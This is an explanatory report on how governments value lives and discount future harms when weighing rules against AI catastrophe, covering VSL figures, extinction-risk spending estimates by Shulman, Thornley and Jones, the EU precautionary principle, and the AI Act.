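Using the highest value of a statistical life (VSL) instead of the lowest makes the benefit about seven times as large, while lowering the discount rate from 7 to 3 percent only triples it. At 3 percent, the rule passes a cost-benefit test if the VSL is above about $4.9 million, so it passes with every American figure, roughly breaks even with the OECD's, and fails with the British one. At 7 percent, the VSL must exceed $15.2 million, and only HHS's high estimate does.

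In practice, HHS raises its value of a statistical life (VSL) by 1.1 percent a year, in line with expected earnings, to about $19.7 million by year 30. The rule's benefits then exceed its costs even at a 7 percent discount rate. Britain's adjustments for growth also bring the rule close to breaking even. The rule's benefit is $19.2 billion at Britain's old health discount rate of 1.5 percent, and $22.4 billion at 3 percent with a VSL that rises by 2 percent a year.

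### Value choices in the VSL

DOT uses one value for every death, regardless of the victim's age or income or the type of risk. OMB's 2003 circular also advises against varying the VSL by age, but suggests that agencies consider showing results in years of life as well, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*. Valuing years of life can give very different results from using a single VSL. At HHS's value of $611,000 per year of life, which assumes a 3 percent discount rate, preventing a death is worth about $5.2 million for someone with ten years left and about $17.8 million for a child with 70 years left.

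Using one value of a statistical life for rich and poor works like an income weight, as the 2023 circular noted. The argument against it is that poorer people may also bear the cost of a safety rule. If the rule raises prices, a poor household may have to buy more safety than it would choose, with money it would rather spend on rent. This objection is weaker when shareholders or richer customers pay, as they might for a rule on AI developers.

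Governments that refuse to vary the VSL by income at home usually accept that it varies between countries. With an income elasticity of 1, a country with a tenth of America's income per person would have a VSL of about $1.4 million. Pega, Momen and colleagues (2026), in *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*, offer interim values for health and environmental projects until the World Health Organization updates its methods. Because the VSL depends on income, they also want analysts to show who gains and who loses. An income-based value helps a poor country avoid spending more on a national road safety programme than its people would want. Someone can accept that use and still reject the same method for an AI catastrophe that kills people in many countries, because it would count most of the deaths for much less than American ones.

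Officials also choose whose preferences to measure. Wage studies leave out children and retired people, and the people who mind danger most tend to avoid dangerous jobs. Dalvi used the median survey answer, which gives no extra weight to people who would pay a lot. The mean does, but cost-benefit analysis normally requires it because the total people would pay is the mean multiplied by the number of people.

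Most studies also measure only what people would pay for their own safety. In 2010 the EPA considered adding a premium for cancer, which people may dread more than accidents, and counting what people would pay to protect others. It still has no separate default for either. People may well dread an AI catastrophe more than a car crash, but no official value accounts for that. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, argues in *As the VSL Turns…* that technical debates about the VSL hide moral decisions.

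### What US agencies have changed since 2025

DOT and HHS have continued their yearly updates under the second Trump administration. In 2024, the Consumer Product Safety Commission set the value for people under 18 at twice the adult figure, up to about $26 million, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. It returned to one value for all ages in February 2026. Power 107's *Federal agency strikes Biden-era value of children's lives* reports that two commissioners had opposed the doubling from the start as "economically questionable and legally risky". If 30 percent of the victims in the example were children, the doubled value would have raised the rule's benefit by 30 percent.

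The EPA has made a much bigger change without changing its VSL. In January 2026, in its analysis of a rule on gas turbines, the agency said it would stop putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, though it would still estimate the emissions in tons (EPA 2026). The change applies to all proposals from the EPA's air office, according to The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026).

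The EPA's reason is that its past estimates gave the public a false sense of precision. It often multiplied tons of pollution by a national average benefit per ton, although the harm from a ton depends on the weather and how many people live nearby. It also thinks the effects of pollution become more uncertain where the air already meets federal standards.

The turbine analysis still gives the costs to three significant figures, at discount rates of both 3 and 7 percent. In *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* (2026), Hubbell and Krupnick, two economists at Resources for the Future, one of whom led the development of the EPA's benefits software, object that costs are uncertain too and that the agency gave cost uncertainty only a few lines. They add that the agency had published ranges and sensitivity tests for decades, and that expert panels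 had repeatedly endorsed its methods. In *Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles* (2026), a commentator in The Regulatory Review agrees with the EPA that it used to exaggerate these benefits, but thinks that dropping them altogether cannot be the solution.

The omitted sums are large. In September the agency repealed most of its 2024 carbon standards for power plants, and EPA (2026) put the savings at up to $310 billion. In November, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated that repealing the car and power plant standards would cause about $780 billion in harm from extra air pollution, on top of the climate damage. The two totals cover different sets of rules, so subtracting one from the other would be misleading.

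The EPA's argument would apply even more strongly to AI. Researchers have studied deaths from fine particles for decades, but they have no record of AI catastrophes to estimate a probability from. An agency that required the same confidence before putting a dollar value on a benefit would report the example rule's $20 billion cost but no dollar value for the 10,000 expected deaths.

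## Official life values applied to human extinction

The EPA stopped assigning a dollar value to some deaths because it thought the evidence too uncertain. By contrast, some researchers outside government have applied official life values to disasters that have never happened. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the US government should fund a $400 billion package against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. Charles Jones (2025) estimates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* what share of national income is worth spending on the risk from AI alone. Shulman has advised the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Thornley worked on the paper at Oxford, and Jones is an economist at Stanford.

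| | Shulman and Thornley | Jones |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a statistical life (VSL) | $7 million, or $11.8 million | $10 million |
| Discount rate | 7%, or 3% | about 1%, on wellbeing |
| Risk | about 1.85% a decade that at least 5 billion people die | 1%, once, that everyone dies |
| Horizon | 10 years | 10 years (tested from 5 to 20) |
| Population | 330 million Americans | one average American |
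| Main result | benefit of $646 billion | spend 15.8% of GDP a year |

### The case for a $400 billion package

Shulman and Thornley start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years: 10 percent for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3 percent for one from engineered pandemics, and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply at least a 17 percent chance that at least one of these events happens within the century, or 1.85 percent per decade if the risk is constant. An average American would then have about a 1 percent chance of dying in such an event within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car crash.

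The package includes vaccine prototypes, a network to monitor waste water for new germs, arms control and AI safety research. Shulman and Thornley assume that it lowers the risk of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in four steps:

1. A catastrophe that kills 5 billion of at most 9 billion people kills at least 5/9 of Americans, so each American's risk falls by about 0.055 points.
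2. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 American lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Ten years of discounting at 7 percent reduces this to $646 billion.

The inputs are deliberately unfavourable. The VSL is the lowest in the Department of Transportation's range, and all costs come at the start of the decade and all benefits at the end. The table shows how the result changes with other inputs.

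| Inputs | Benefit | Benefit divided by cost |
|---|---|---|
| Main calculation | $646 billion | 1.6 |
| Only life-years of Americans alive in 2025 | $517 billion | 1.3 |
| $100,000 per year of healthy life, no VSL | $412 billion | 1.0 |
| $50,000 per year of healthy life, no VSL | $206 billion | 0.5 |
| VSL of $11.8 million, 3% discount rate | $1.6 trillion | 4 |
| The same, with a 0.5-point cut in risk | $8.05 trillion | 20 |

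Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the package's effect than 0.1. They support the lower figure with a thought experiment in which the reader imagines all the worlds consistent with present evidence. They claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of those worlds, and they call this a low bar. Ord's estimates make the claim plausible but aren't used in the four steps. The package breaks even if it cuts the risk by 0.062 percentage points.

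A single total also combines very different parts. About 94 percent of the itemised cost is for biological threats, and at most $10 billion is for AI. On the same inputs, the AI spending pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. The pandemic measures can also be justified by the cost of COVID-19, which one estimate puts at $16 trillion for the United States. Cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures cost. AI has caused no comparable disaster on which to base a similar estimate.

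Britain could not justify the package alone, because it has a smaller population and a lower VSL. The same cut in risk would save about 38,000 British lives, worth about $85 billion at Britain's $3 million VSL and a 3 percent discount rate. Shulman and Thornley suggest that countries share the cost of measures that are too expensive for any one of them.

The example rule also cuts a risk by one in a thousand, but the catastrophe it addresses would kill 10 million people. If the catastrophe killed 5 billion, the rule would save an expected 181,500 American lives 30 years from now. Those lives alone are worth $238 billion today at a 7 percent discount rate and a $10 million VSL, or $72 billion at the British VSL. The rule would therefore pass even with defaults that make it fail when the catastrophe kills 10 million.

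### Pricing a 1 percent risk of death

Jones begins by valuing a life at $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1 percent risk of death worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year of American GDP per head (about $85,000), and across 340 million people it comes to $34 trillion. Avoiding certain death would be worth $3.4 quadrillion, or more than 110 years of the country's output, which nobody could pay.

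The multiplication fails for large changes in risk because the VSL is a price for small ones, often around 1 in 10,000. Shulman and Thornley's package is fairly close to that range, lowering each American's risk by 5.5 in 10,000 over a decade, but Jones applies the VSL to a risk of 100 in 10,000. Most people could find $1,000 by giving up a holiday, but many would have to give up their home to find $36,000.

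Jones allows for this with a utility function, a formula that turns consumption into wellbeing:

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − θ) / (1 − θ)

Here c is consumption, θ is the elasticity of marginal utility (μ in the Ramsey rule), and ū is a constant that sets how much better it is to be alive than dead. Jones sets θ to 2 and requires consumption and safety spending to add up to income.

The next table applies this function to someone who consumes $56,000 a year, the American average, and who must pay or receive the whole sum within one year.

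| Risk of death | VSL times risk | Most the person would pay to avoid it | Least the person would accept to bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $990 | $1,030 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $8,500 | $12,300 |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $36,000 | no sum is enough |
| 1 in 10 | $1 million | $53,000 | no sum is enough |
| Certain death | $10 million | $55,700 | no sum is enough |

The utility function barely changes how much people would pay to avoid a small risk, and it keeps the amount for a large risk within what they can afford. The correction is smaller if people can spread the payments. With payments spread over ten years, avoiding a 1 percent risk is worth about 15 percent of consumption a year, compared with 18 percent by plain multiplication.

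The amount the person would pay to avoid a large risk now depends heavily on θ. To avoid the 1 percent risk, the person would pay about $47,000 within one year if θ is 1 and $30,000 if it is 3. Evidence about risks of 1 in 10,000 can't show which value of θ is right, because both give almost exactly $1,000 at that scale.

The last column matters when a company exposes people to a risk they never agreed to. Asking what they would pay for safety takes the danger as the starting point, while asking what payment they would accept to bear the risk takes safety as the starting point. The two amounts are nearly the same for the small risks in ordinary regulation but not for a 1 percent risk of death, where choosing between them is a value judgment.

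### How much the Jones model would spend

In the full model, an average American decides how much to spend to lower a one-time 1 percent risk of extinction ten years away. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The person discounts future wellbeing by about 1 percent a year and gives no weight to later generations. Because a 40-year-old will be ten years older by then, Jones reduces the value of a life from $10 million to $7.5 million.

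In the model, the best plan is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

| Change to the baseline | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Value of life after AI of $5 million | 8.3% |
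| Value of life after AI of $15 million | 20.2% |
| Extinction risk 20 years away | 10.2% |
| Some weight on one future generation | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in a third of them, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it.

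These results are hard to reconcile with Jones's inputs. Spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, would lower the risk of death by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person. The 15.8 percent plan costs about $134,000 per person over ten years and reduces risk by an amount worth about $33,000.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The model measures the value of a life in years of consumption but counts ten years of payments as one, which understates the cost about tenfold. With all ten years counted, the best level of spending is zero in every row of the table, including the baseline, except the last, where it is 2.7 percent. The best level is about 8 percent if the risk is 5 percent, the lower of the two median answers in a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers. Jones was still quoting the 8 percent average from his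 simulations when Gilson (2026) interviewed him in January.

A weaker claim holds without the model. Spending 1 percent of GDP a year for ten years costs about $3.1 trillion. At $10 million per life and without discounting, the spending is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction from 1 percent to about 0.91 percent.

The two analyses differ mainly on how much spending can reduce the risk. Shulman and Thornley assume that $400 billion cuts the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. In Jones's baseline, the same amount cuts the risk of extinction by about 0.0045 percentage points, a reduction about 22 times smaller. Neither figure comes from data. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (OOMs are orders of magnitude) worried that spending $100 billion a year could do harm, since many people in the field already accuse one another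 of making the danger worse.

### Whether extinction is the sum of individual deaths

Both analyses value a catastrophe by adding up individual deaths. Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, questions in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* whether society's loss from extinction equals that sum. Lashkari also points out that some existential catastrophes, such as an extreme concentration of power, might not kill anyone. A VSL does not capture the loss of freedom or control. Ord's 10 percent estimate for AI covers any permanent destruction of humanity's potential, so part of it may be for catastrophes that kill no one, but Shulman and Thornley count all of it as events that kill at least 5 billion people.

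Government spending to prevent extinction suggests a much lower value of life than the VSL. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, estimates that about $3 billion of American spending on asteroid deflection lowered the chance of an asteroid destroying the United States, or a substantial part of it, by 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. That is about 4,100 expected lives saved at roughly $0.75 million each, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses.

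This doesn't show that people care little about extinction. In a 2023 survey, only 9 percent of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. Chevalier suggests that the public may be unable to judge whether spending on such unlikely events is adequate. Countries can also rely on others to pay, because deflecting an asteroid protects everyone. She expects both problems to be worse for AI, but still considers it incontrovertible that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk.

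According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the judge Richard Posner had earlier put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, using $50,000 per life. He derived that value from what people pay to avoid very unlikely deaths. Extrapolating from this different part of the risk scale made his value per life 1/200 of Jones's $10 million.

### Leaving out people not yet born

The main calculations give no weight to people who have not been born, which Shulman and Thornley consider a strength. Many voters do not think it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. Counting those generations could also justify extreme spending. If a trillion people could live in the future and a government valued each life at $7 million without discounting, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth $7 trillion, more than a fifth of America's yearly output. Shulman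 and Thornley argue that a government acting on such sums would lose most of its support, because it would have to raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care for tiny reductions in risk.

They also think that leaving future people out of the analysis does those people little harm, because measures such as AI safety research protect both present and future people, and each additional measure does less good than the last. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that an engineered germ destroys civilisation, and that either of two measures would halve the risk. The first removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, but the second then removes only 0.25.

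Refuges in which a few survivors could rebuild civilisation are an exception, because they would save hardly anyone alive today. For these, Shulman and Thornley would count what citizens are willing to pay out of moral conviction. At $5 per American, that comes to $1.65 billion a year. The amount could grow if more people thought about the long run. In one survey, the share of people who judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction rose from 23 to 50 percent after a prompt to consider long-term consequences.

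The claim that little is lost depends on effective measures being cheap. In Jones's baseline, with ten years of costs counted, a person who cares only about people alive today would spend nothing, while one who also gives some weight to a single future generation would spend 2.7 percent of GDP. Giving that weight requires far less than the unlimited sacrifice that Shulman and Thornley fear. A government could adopt such a weight, although the official guidance does not set its size.

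Counting only present people can also favour taking the risk. Jones (2025), in slides from November, considers an AI that raises growth to 10 percent a year but has a one-time chance of killing everyone. With θ at 1, people should accept a risk of up to 33 percent. With θ at 2 or 3, the limit falls to 2 percent or less, because extra consumption matters less to people who are already rich. But if the AI also halves death rates by curing diseases, even someone with a θ of 3 should accept a risk of about 25 percent. To a person who counts only their own life, dying from AI is no worse than dying from cancer, even though a death from cancer leaves other people alive to have children.

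*The Economics of p(doom)* also models a single representative person but reaches a more cautious result. In some scenarios, that person would prefer not to develop the technology at all.

### Doubts about the probabilities

Both analyses need a probability that nobody can measure, and forecasters disagree widely even about better-understood threats. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) takes two estimates of the yearly risk of biological catastrophe from a forecasting tournament. Forecasters with strong track records put it at 0.0021 percent, and subject experts put it at 0.0385 percent, about 18 times higher. If Shulman and Thornley's 1.85 percent were too high by the same factor, the risk for the decade would be about 0.1 percent, and their package would have to eliminate it entirely to achieve the cut they assume.

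Lashkari also questions the surveys of AI researchers, because people are bad at judging small probabilities and their answers depend on how a question is framed. He quotes a critic who objects that believers in existential risk funded and worded the best-known survey.

Shulman and Thornley accept that their estimates for AI are the most speculative, but argue that the figures need not be accurate because it is often enough for the risk to exceed some low value. A forum post, *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth*, reruns their approach with the tournament's much lower forecasts and still finds quite high spending justified, if sufficiently cost-effective measures exist.

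A low threshold can make the method oversensitive, as Posner's analysis of a particle accelerator shows. He put the research benefit at $2.1 billion, the cost at $1.7 billion, and the chance that the machine would destroy the world at one in a million over ten years. He valued extinction at $500 trillion after discounting, so the expected loss was $500 million and the project failed by $100 million. If he had used $10 million a life instead of $50,000, the expected loss would have been $100 billion. Few experiments could pass such a test, even though nobody can tell a one-in-a-million chance from one in a billion.

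*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) argues that cost-benefit analysis does not apply to risks of ruin. It treats the harm from ruin as infinite because ruin is permanent, so any probability above zero outweighs every possible gain. But refusing a technology can also carry a risk of ruin. If slowing AI delayed a defence against an engineered pandemic, both choices would have infinite expected harm, and the rule could not rank them.

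Lashkari mentions a less extreme alternative, in which the decision-maker considers a range of plausible probabilities and plans for the worst of them. If the plausible risk of extinction ran from 0.1 to 5 percent, a government would act as if it were 5 percent. This gives a finite answer, but one that depends on where the range ends, which is open to dispute. An analyst could instead report a break-even figure, as OMB suggested in 2023. At $10 million a life, without discounting, each $1 billion spent breaks even if it takes 1 in 3.4 million off the chance that all 340 million Americans die.

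## The European Commission's precautionary principle

Every estimate so far has needed a probability, and nobody has a reliable one for AI. European Union officials can also justify a safety rule by the precautionary principle, which lets them act before scientists can say how large a risk is. The main official account of the principle is the *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), from the European Commission, the EU executive that drafts its laws. The Commission's version is milder than the one in the last section, in which any chance of ruin outweighs every possible gain.

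Two years earlier, the EU's highest court had upheld a ban on British beef exports imposed because of mad cow disease, ruling that the EU did not have to wait for proof of how serious the danger was. The Commission's guidelines cover risks to the environment and to human, animal and plant health, so they cover an AI catastrophe that kills people but may not cover one that only takes away people's freedom.

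### When officials can use it

Officials can invoke the principle when someone has identified a possible harm and a scientific evaluation has left the risk too uncertain to determine. The European Commission wants evaluators to first try to identify the hazard, assess how severe the harm could be, estimate how many people are exposed, and combine these into an estimate of the overall risk. For an AI model that might help someone make a dangerous germ, researchers can test what the model knows and count its users, but they cannot complete the last step because there is no record of such attacks from which to estimate a probability.

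The Commission tells officials that the lack of a numerical estimate does not justify inaction. It also tells them to take account of a minority scientific view if the scientists who hold it are credible. This matters for AI because experts disagree widely about the danger. The principle cannot be invoked on the basis of a vague worry or used to justify arbitrary decisions.

Scientists evaluate the risk, and politicians decide whether to accept it, which the Commission calls "an eminently political responsibility". This decision is separate from the caution scientists build into their estimates, such as the safety margin they add when extrapolating from animals to people. Politicians facing an uncertain risk can ban a product, pay for research, warn the public or do nothing. Courts overturn their choice only if they made an obvious error, misused their powers or clearly exceeded them.

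### The conditions on a measure

If politicians decide to act, the measure has to meet the conditions that apply to any other way of managing risk.

| Condition | What officials have to check | Question for the example rule |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality | The measure reaches the chosen level of protection, and no less restrictive one would | Would a cheaper rule make people as safe? |
| Non-discrimination | Comparable cases get the same treatment | Does it treat European and foreign developers alike? |
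| Consistency | The measure resembles those in similar areas where the data are complete | Is it about as strict as the rules for medicines? |
| Costs and benefits | Acting is better overall than not acting | Is the added safety worth $20 billion and any delay to useful AI? |
| Review | New research can change the measure | What evidence would justify relaxing it? |

Officials examining costs and benefits should include an economic cost-benefit analysis where appropriate and feasible, but the result does not bind them. They can also consider whether the public will accept the measure, and a society may choose to pay more to protect something it cares about. Following the EU courts, the Commission gives public health more weight than economic considerations, but it does not specify how much more.

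A measure can also specify who must produce the evidence. For medicines, pesticides and food additives, lawmakers have reversed the usual burden of proof, so a company must do the research to show that its product is safe before selling it. The Commission lets officials do the same for other products case by case, but refuses to make it a general rule.

### The example rule under precaution

A cost-benefit analyst checks whether the example rule's $100 billion benefit, after discounting, exceeds its $20 billion cost, while an official applying the precautionary principle considers whether a catastrophe that kills 10 million people is plausible and whether the rule is a proportionate response to it.

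The European Commission wants officials to take account of harms that appear only after ten or twenty years or that affect future generations, because people can reduce such risks only at the time of exposure. Officials need no discount rate to do this. Similarly, once developers release an AI model for anyone to download, nobody can take it back.

The official also doesn't have to defend the figure of one in a thousand, but proportionality is hard to judge without some idea of probability. If the rule lowered the chance of catastrophe by only one in a billion, the $20 billion would avert a hundredth of an expected death, and almost anyone would call that disproportionate. That judgment relies on a rough probability, which other people cannot check unless it is stated.

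The Commission tells officials to compare the "most likely" consequences of acting and not acting, which fits catastrophes badly. Unless an AI catastrophe is more likely than not, the most likely outcome is that none happens, with or without a rule meant to prevent one. Under a literal reading, the rule would therefore have a cost and no benefit. In an annex, the Commission suggests that evaluators with poor data could assume the worst case, which would make the rule look far more valuable. It acknowledges that assuming the worst at every step exaggerates the real risk.

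The main value choice is the level of protection. An alternative rule might cost $8 billion and lower the chance of catastrophe by half as much as the example rule would. At a 3 percent discount rate and $10 million per death, its net benefits would be $12.6 billion, compared with $21.2 billion for the example rule, so a cost-benefit analyst would choose the example rule. Under the precautionary principle, the choice depends on what politicians consider safe enough. If the alternative meets that standard, the example rule is more restrictive than necessary and officials should reject it. The precautionary principle can therefore lead to a weaker rule than cost-benefit analysis would.

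Officials also have to choose what to compare AI with. They will want developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it if they treat AI like medicines, but not if they treat it like other software. The Commission also has them compare the overall cost to the EU, where only about 550,000 of the 10 million victims would live if they were spread evenly across the world's population.

### The EU's own discount rate

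For the economic part of the analysis, the EU uses its ordinary cost-benefit guidance. The European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2025* (2025) recommends a social discount rate of 3 percent after inflation, down from 4 percent in the 2017 edition. Commission staff describe the time preference and opportunity cost approaches, but they take the rate from the Commission's advice on appraising EU-funded projects between 2021 and 2027 instead of deriving it from either approach. The same rate applies to every kind of project, although the staff note that many countries use a lower one for health or the environment.

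The example rule's benefit is $24.2 billion at a 3 percent discount rate, using the OECD's recommended VSL for the EU (about $5.9 million after adjusting for inflation). The Commission also wants analysts to try rates at least one point higher and lower. The benefit is $32.5 billion at 2 percent and $18.1 billion at 4 percent, so the rule would have failed under the 2017 default of 4 percent.

The staff acknowledge that no "objective value free" approach exists and that discounting can be criticised for excluding future generations. In one of their examples, the option whose benefits arrive latest ranks first of three at a discount rate of 1 percent and last at 10 percent.

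### Sunstein's objection

Cass Sunstein, an American law professor who later ran OMB's regulatory review office, is one of the principle's best-known critics. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the principle gives no guidance in its strong form, which he defines as requiring regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Regulation creates risks too. Slow approval of new medicines protects patients from harmful drugs but also delays their access to helpful ones. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. Avoiding every possible harm would therefore mean rejecting both the ban and the decision not to impose one.

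The same objection applies to AI. About 60 million people die each year. If the example rule delayed medical progress enough to raise that number by one part in 6,000 for a single year, it would cause 10,000 deaths, as many as it is expected to prevent. A strict precautionary principle would then both require the rule, because of the possible catastrophe, and forbid it, because of the delay.

Sunstein thinks the principle seems useful only because people overlook some of the risks. They mind losses more than missed gains, and they notice dangers that come easily to mind. People can easily picture an AI disaster, but they can't name the patients who would have lived if a cure had arrived sooner. Sunstein still thinks it is worth spending a lot of money to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths, which amounts to one expected death.

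### Weaker versions of the principle

Most official versions of the principle are weaker than the one Sunstein attacks. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed not to put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage because scientists were uncertain. Sunstein calls weak versions like this a truism, useful mainly against people who demand proof before doing anything. He finds the Commission's guidelines "generally quite sensible", because officials have to examine the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting. But he objects to putting health ahead of economics, because a tiny improvement in health would not justify an enormous expense, and large expenses can themselves damage people's health.

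The law professor Richard Stewart distinguishes four versions, which Sunstein lists. The last column shows what each might mean for AI.

| Version | What it requires when a serious harm is uncertain | Possible AI rule |
|---|---|---|
| Non-preclusion | Uncertainty does not prevent regulation | The government may adopt the example rule but does not have to |
| Margin of safety | Activity stays below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm | Developers stop well short of abilities that tests show to be dangerous |
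| Best available technology | The best safeguards, unless supporters show there is no appreciable risk | Every advanced model gets the strongest known safeguards |
| Prohibitory | A ban, unless supporters show there is no appreciable risk | No release until the developer shows that the model is safe |

Sunstein's objection applies most strongly to a ban, which gives up all of AI's benefits, and barely applies to non-preclusion. He suggests matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify a duty to tell the public, and still stronger evidence a regulation.

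Once officials count the benefits they would give up, the principle no longer rules out every option, but it becomes much more like cost-benefit analysis. The main difference is that officials could still act under the Commission's guidelines when they have no probability for a harm, whereas an agency that follows the EPA's recent approach to air pollution would leave the benefit of preventing it out of the total.

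A defender of precaution can also point out that the measures are provisional. If research shows that an AI rule was unnecessary, the government can lift it and the benefits arrive late, whereas nobody can undo a catastrophe. This is a good reason to lean towards caution, but people who die waiting for a cure never benefit from it. The Commission would also keep a measure for as long as the science is inconclusive and the risk seems too high, which for AI could be decades.

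### Precaution in the EU's AI rules

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems into tiers that range from almost no obligations to a ban. For high-risk systems, the Commission's draft would have required developers to reduce risks "as far as possible". *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) calls that unworkable because it gives developers no principled point at which to stop reducing risks, and recommends a standard of reasonableness that weighs costs against benefits. Ebers (2024) doubts that the final Act is truly based on risk, partly because it lacks a risk-benefit analysis.

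Lawmakers did shift part of the burden of evidence. Since August 2025, developers of the most advanced general-purpose models have had to evaluate the large-scale risks their models might create, which the Act calls systemic risks. Unlike a medicine, though, a model does not need official approval before release.

The principle appears by name in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), which developers can follow to show that they comply with those duties. Signatories recognise the importance of precaution for risks that existing data are too limited to assess fully, a condition close to the trigger in the 2000 guidelines. The practical effect is modest. Under the Code, signatories should extrapolate from current trends in research and adoption when they identify risks, to consider what their models may soon be able to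 do.

The Code also partly answers Sunstein's objection. Its drafters wanted safety measures to be proportionate and to preserve useful abilities, for example by reducing biological risks without unduly weakening a model's ability to help with medicine. The Code still relies on probabilities, because signatories have to estimate each systemic risk and the Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm.

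The Code differs most from the 2000 guidelines in who decides how much risk is acceptable. In 2000 the Commission treated this as a political judgement. Under the Code, each company writes and justifies its own criteria for accepting systemic risk and gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. The AI Office can assess whether the company complies with the law, but the company makes the first judgement about how much risk to the public is acceptable.

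Some AI Office staff, writing in a personal capacity, have described how precaution could affect the amount of testing they require. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) call it a binding principle of EU administrative law and suggest starting with cheap tests and moving to more demanding ones only if the results are worrying or unclear.

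Mougan and colleagues give the example of testing whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in software. The evaluator could begin by showing the model which part of the code contains the flaw. A model that clearly fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, so the evaluator can stop. If the model succeeds, the evaluator moves on to tests that are more realistic but cost more to run. Proportionality is a reason to choose the least burdensome test that gives enough information, and precaution is a reason to continue until the evaluator is confident about the risk. They accept that balancing the two takes a value judgement. Their method helps a regulator decide how much evidence to collect, but not how much risk to accept.

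### The move to simpler rules

EU lawmakers have since tried to make the rules less burdensome. A 2026 law called the Digital Omnibus on AI postpones the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. In the law's opening recitals, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, lawmakers explain that technical standards were late and that compliance was harder than expected. The recitals do not mention precaution. Lawmakers wrote that they did not want to reduce protection, but the delay leaves people without the postponed safeguards in the meantime. The law also bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Those harms are already well documented, so lawmakers did not need a precautionary argument for the bans.

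Under the European Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (April 2026), officials will still weigh costs and benefits when they assess new laws. Even for the most urgent proposals, they must publish, within three months, an analysis that includes both. The Commission will also revise the toolbox that contains the 3 percent discount rate.

The plan includes more sunset clauses, which make a law lapse on a set date, where the Commission thinks them appropriate. These fit poorly with the 2000 guidelines, under which how long a precautionary measure lasts depends more on the state of the science than on a fixed date. If the example rule lapsed after ten years, it would not be in force in year 30, when the catastrophe might happen, unless lawmakers renewed it. To win renewal, supporters would have to show that the danger was still serious enough, perhaps with no better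 evidence than they had at the start.

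## What official analyses of AI rules have counted

The disputes over discount rates and the value of a statistical life (VSL) have so far made no difference to four prominent AI rules in the EU and the United States, because none of the agencies behind them put a money value on an AI catastrophe. The rules are the EU's AI Act, a 2024 proposal that American AI developers report to the government, and two sets of American limits on chip exports, from January 2025 and November 2026.

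### The AI Act's compliance costs

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), which accompanied its proposal for the AI Act, relied mainly on the Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) for the financial effects. That study was written by outside researchers and consultants. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* criticises it for calculating only the total cost of compliance. The UK report calls this an important first step, but says it leaves out how much of the cost companies pass on to consumers, whether small firms suffer more, and whether regulation makes people trust AI more.

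The study's best-known estimate is the cost of a quality management system, the written procedures a company follows to keep its products up to standard. The Act requires these systems for high-risk AI. CEPS (2021), a Brussels think tank that worked on the study, estimated that a new system would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,400 a year to maintain.

The Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, then warned that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, which is about the top of the set-up range plus a year of maintenance. CEPS replied that only a company with no quality management system would pay the full amount, and that the cost falls for later products.

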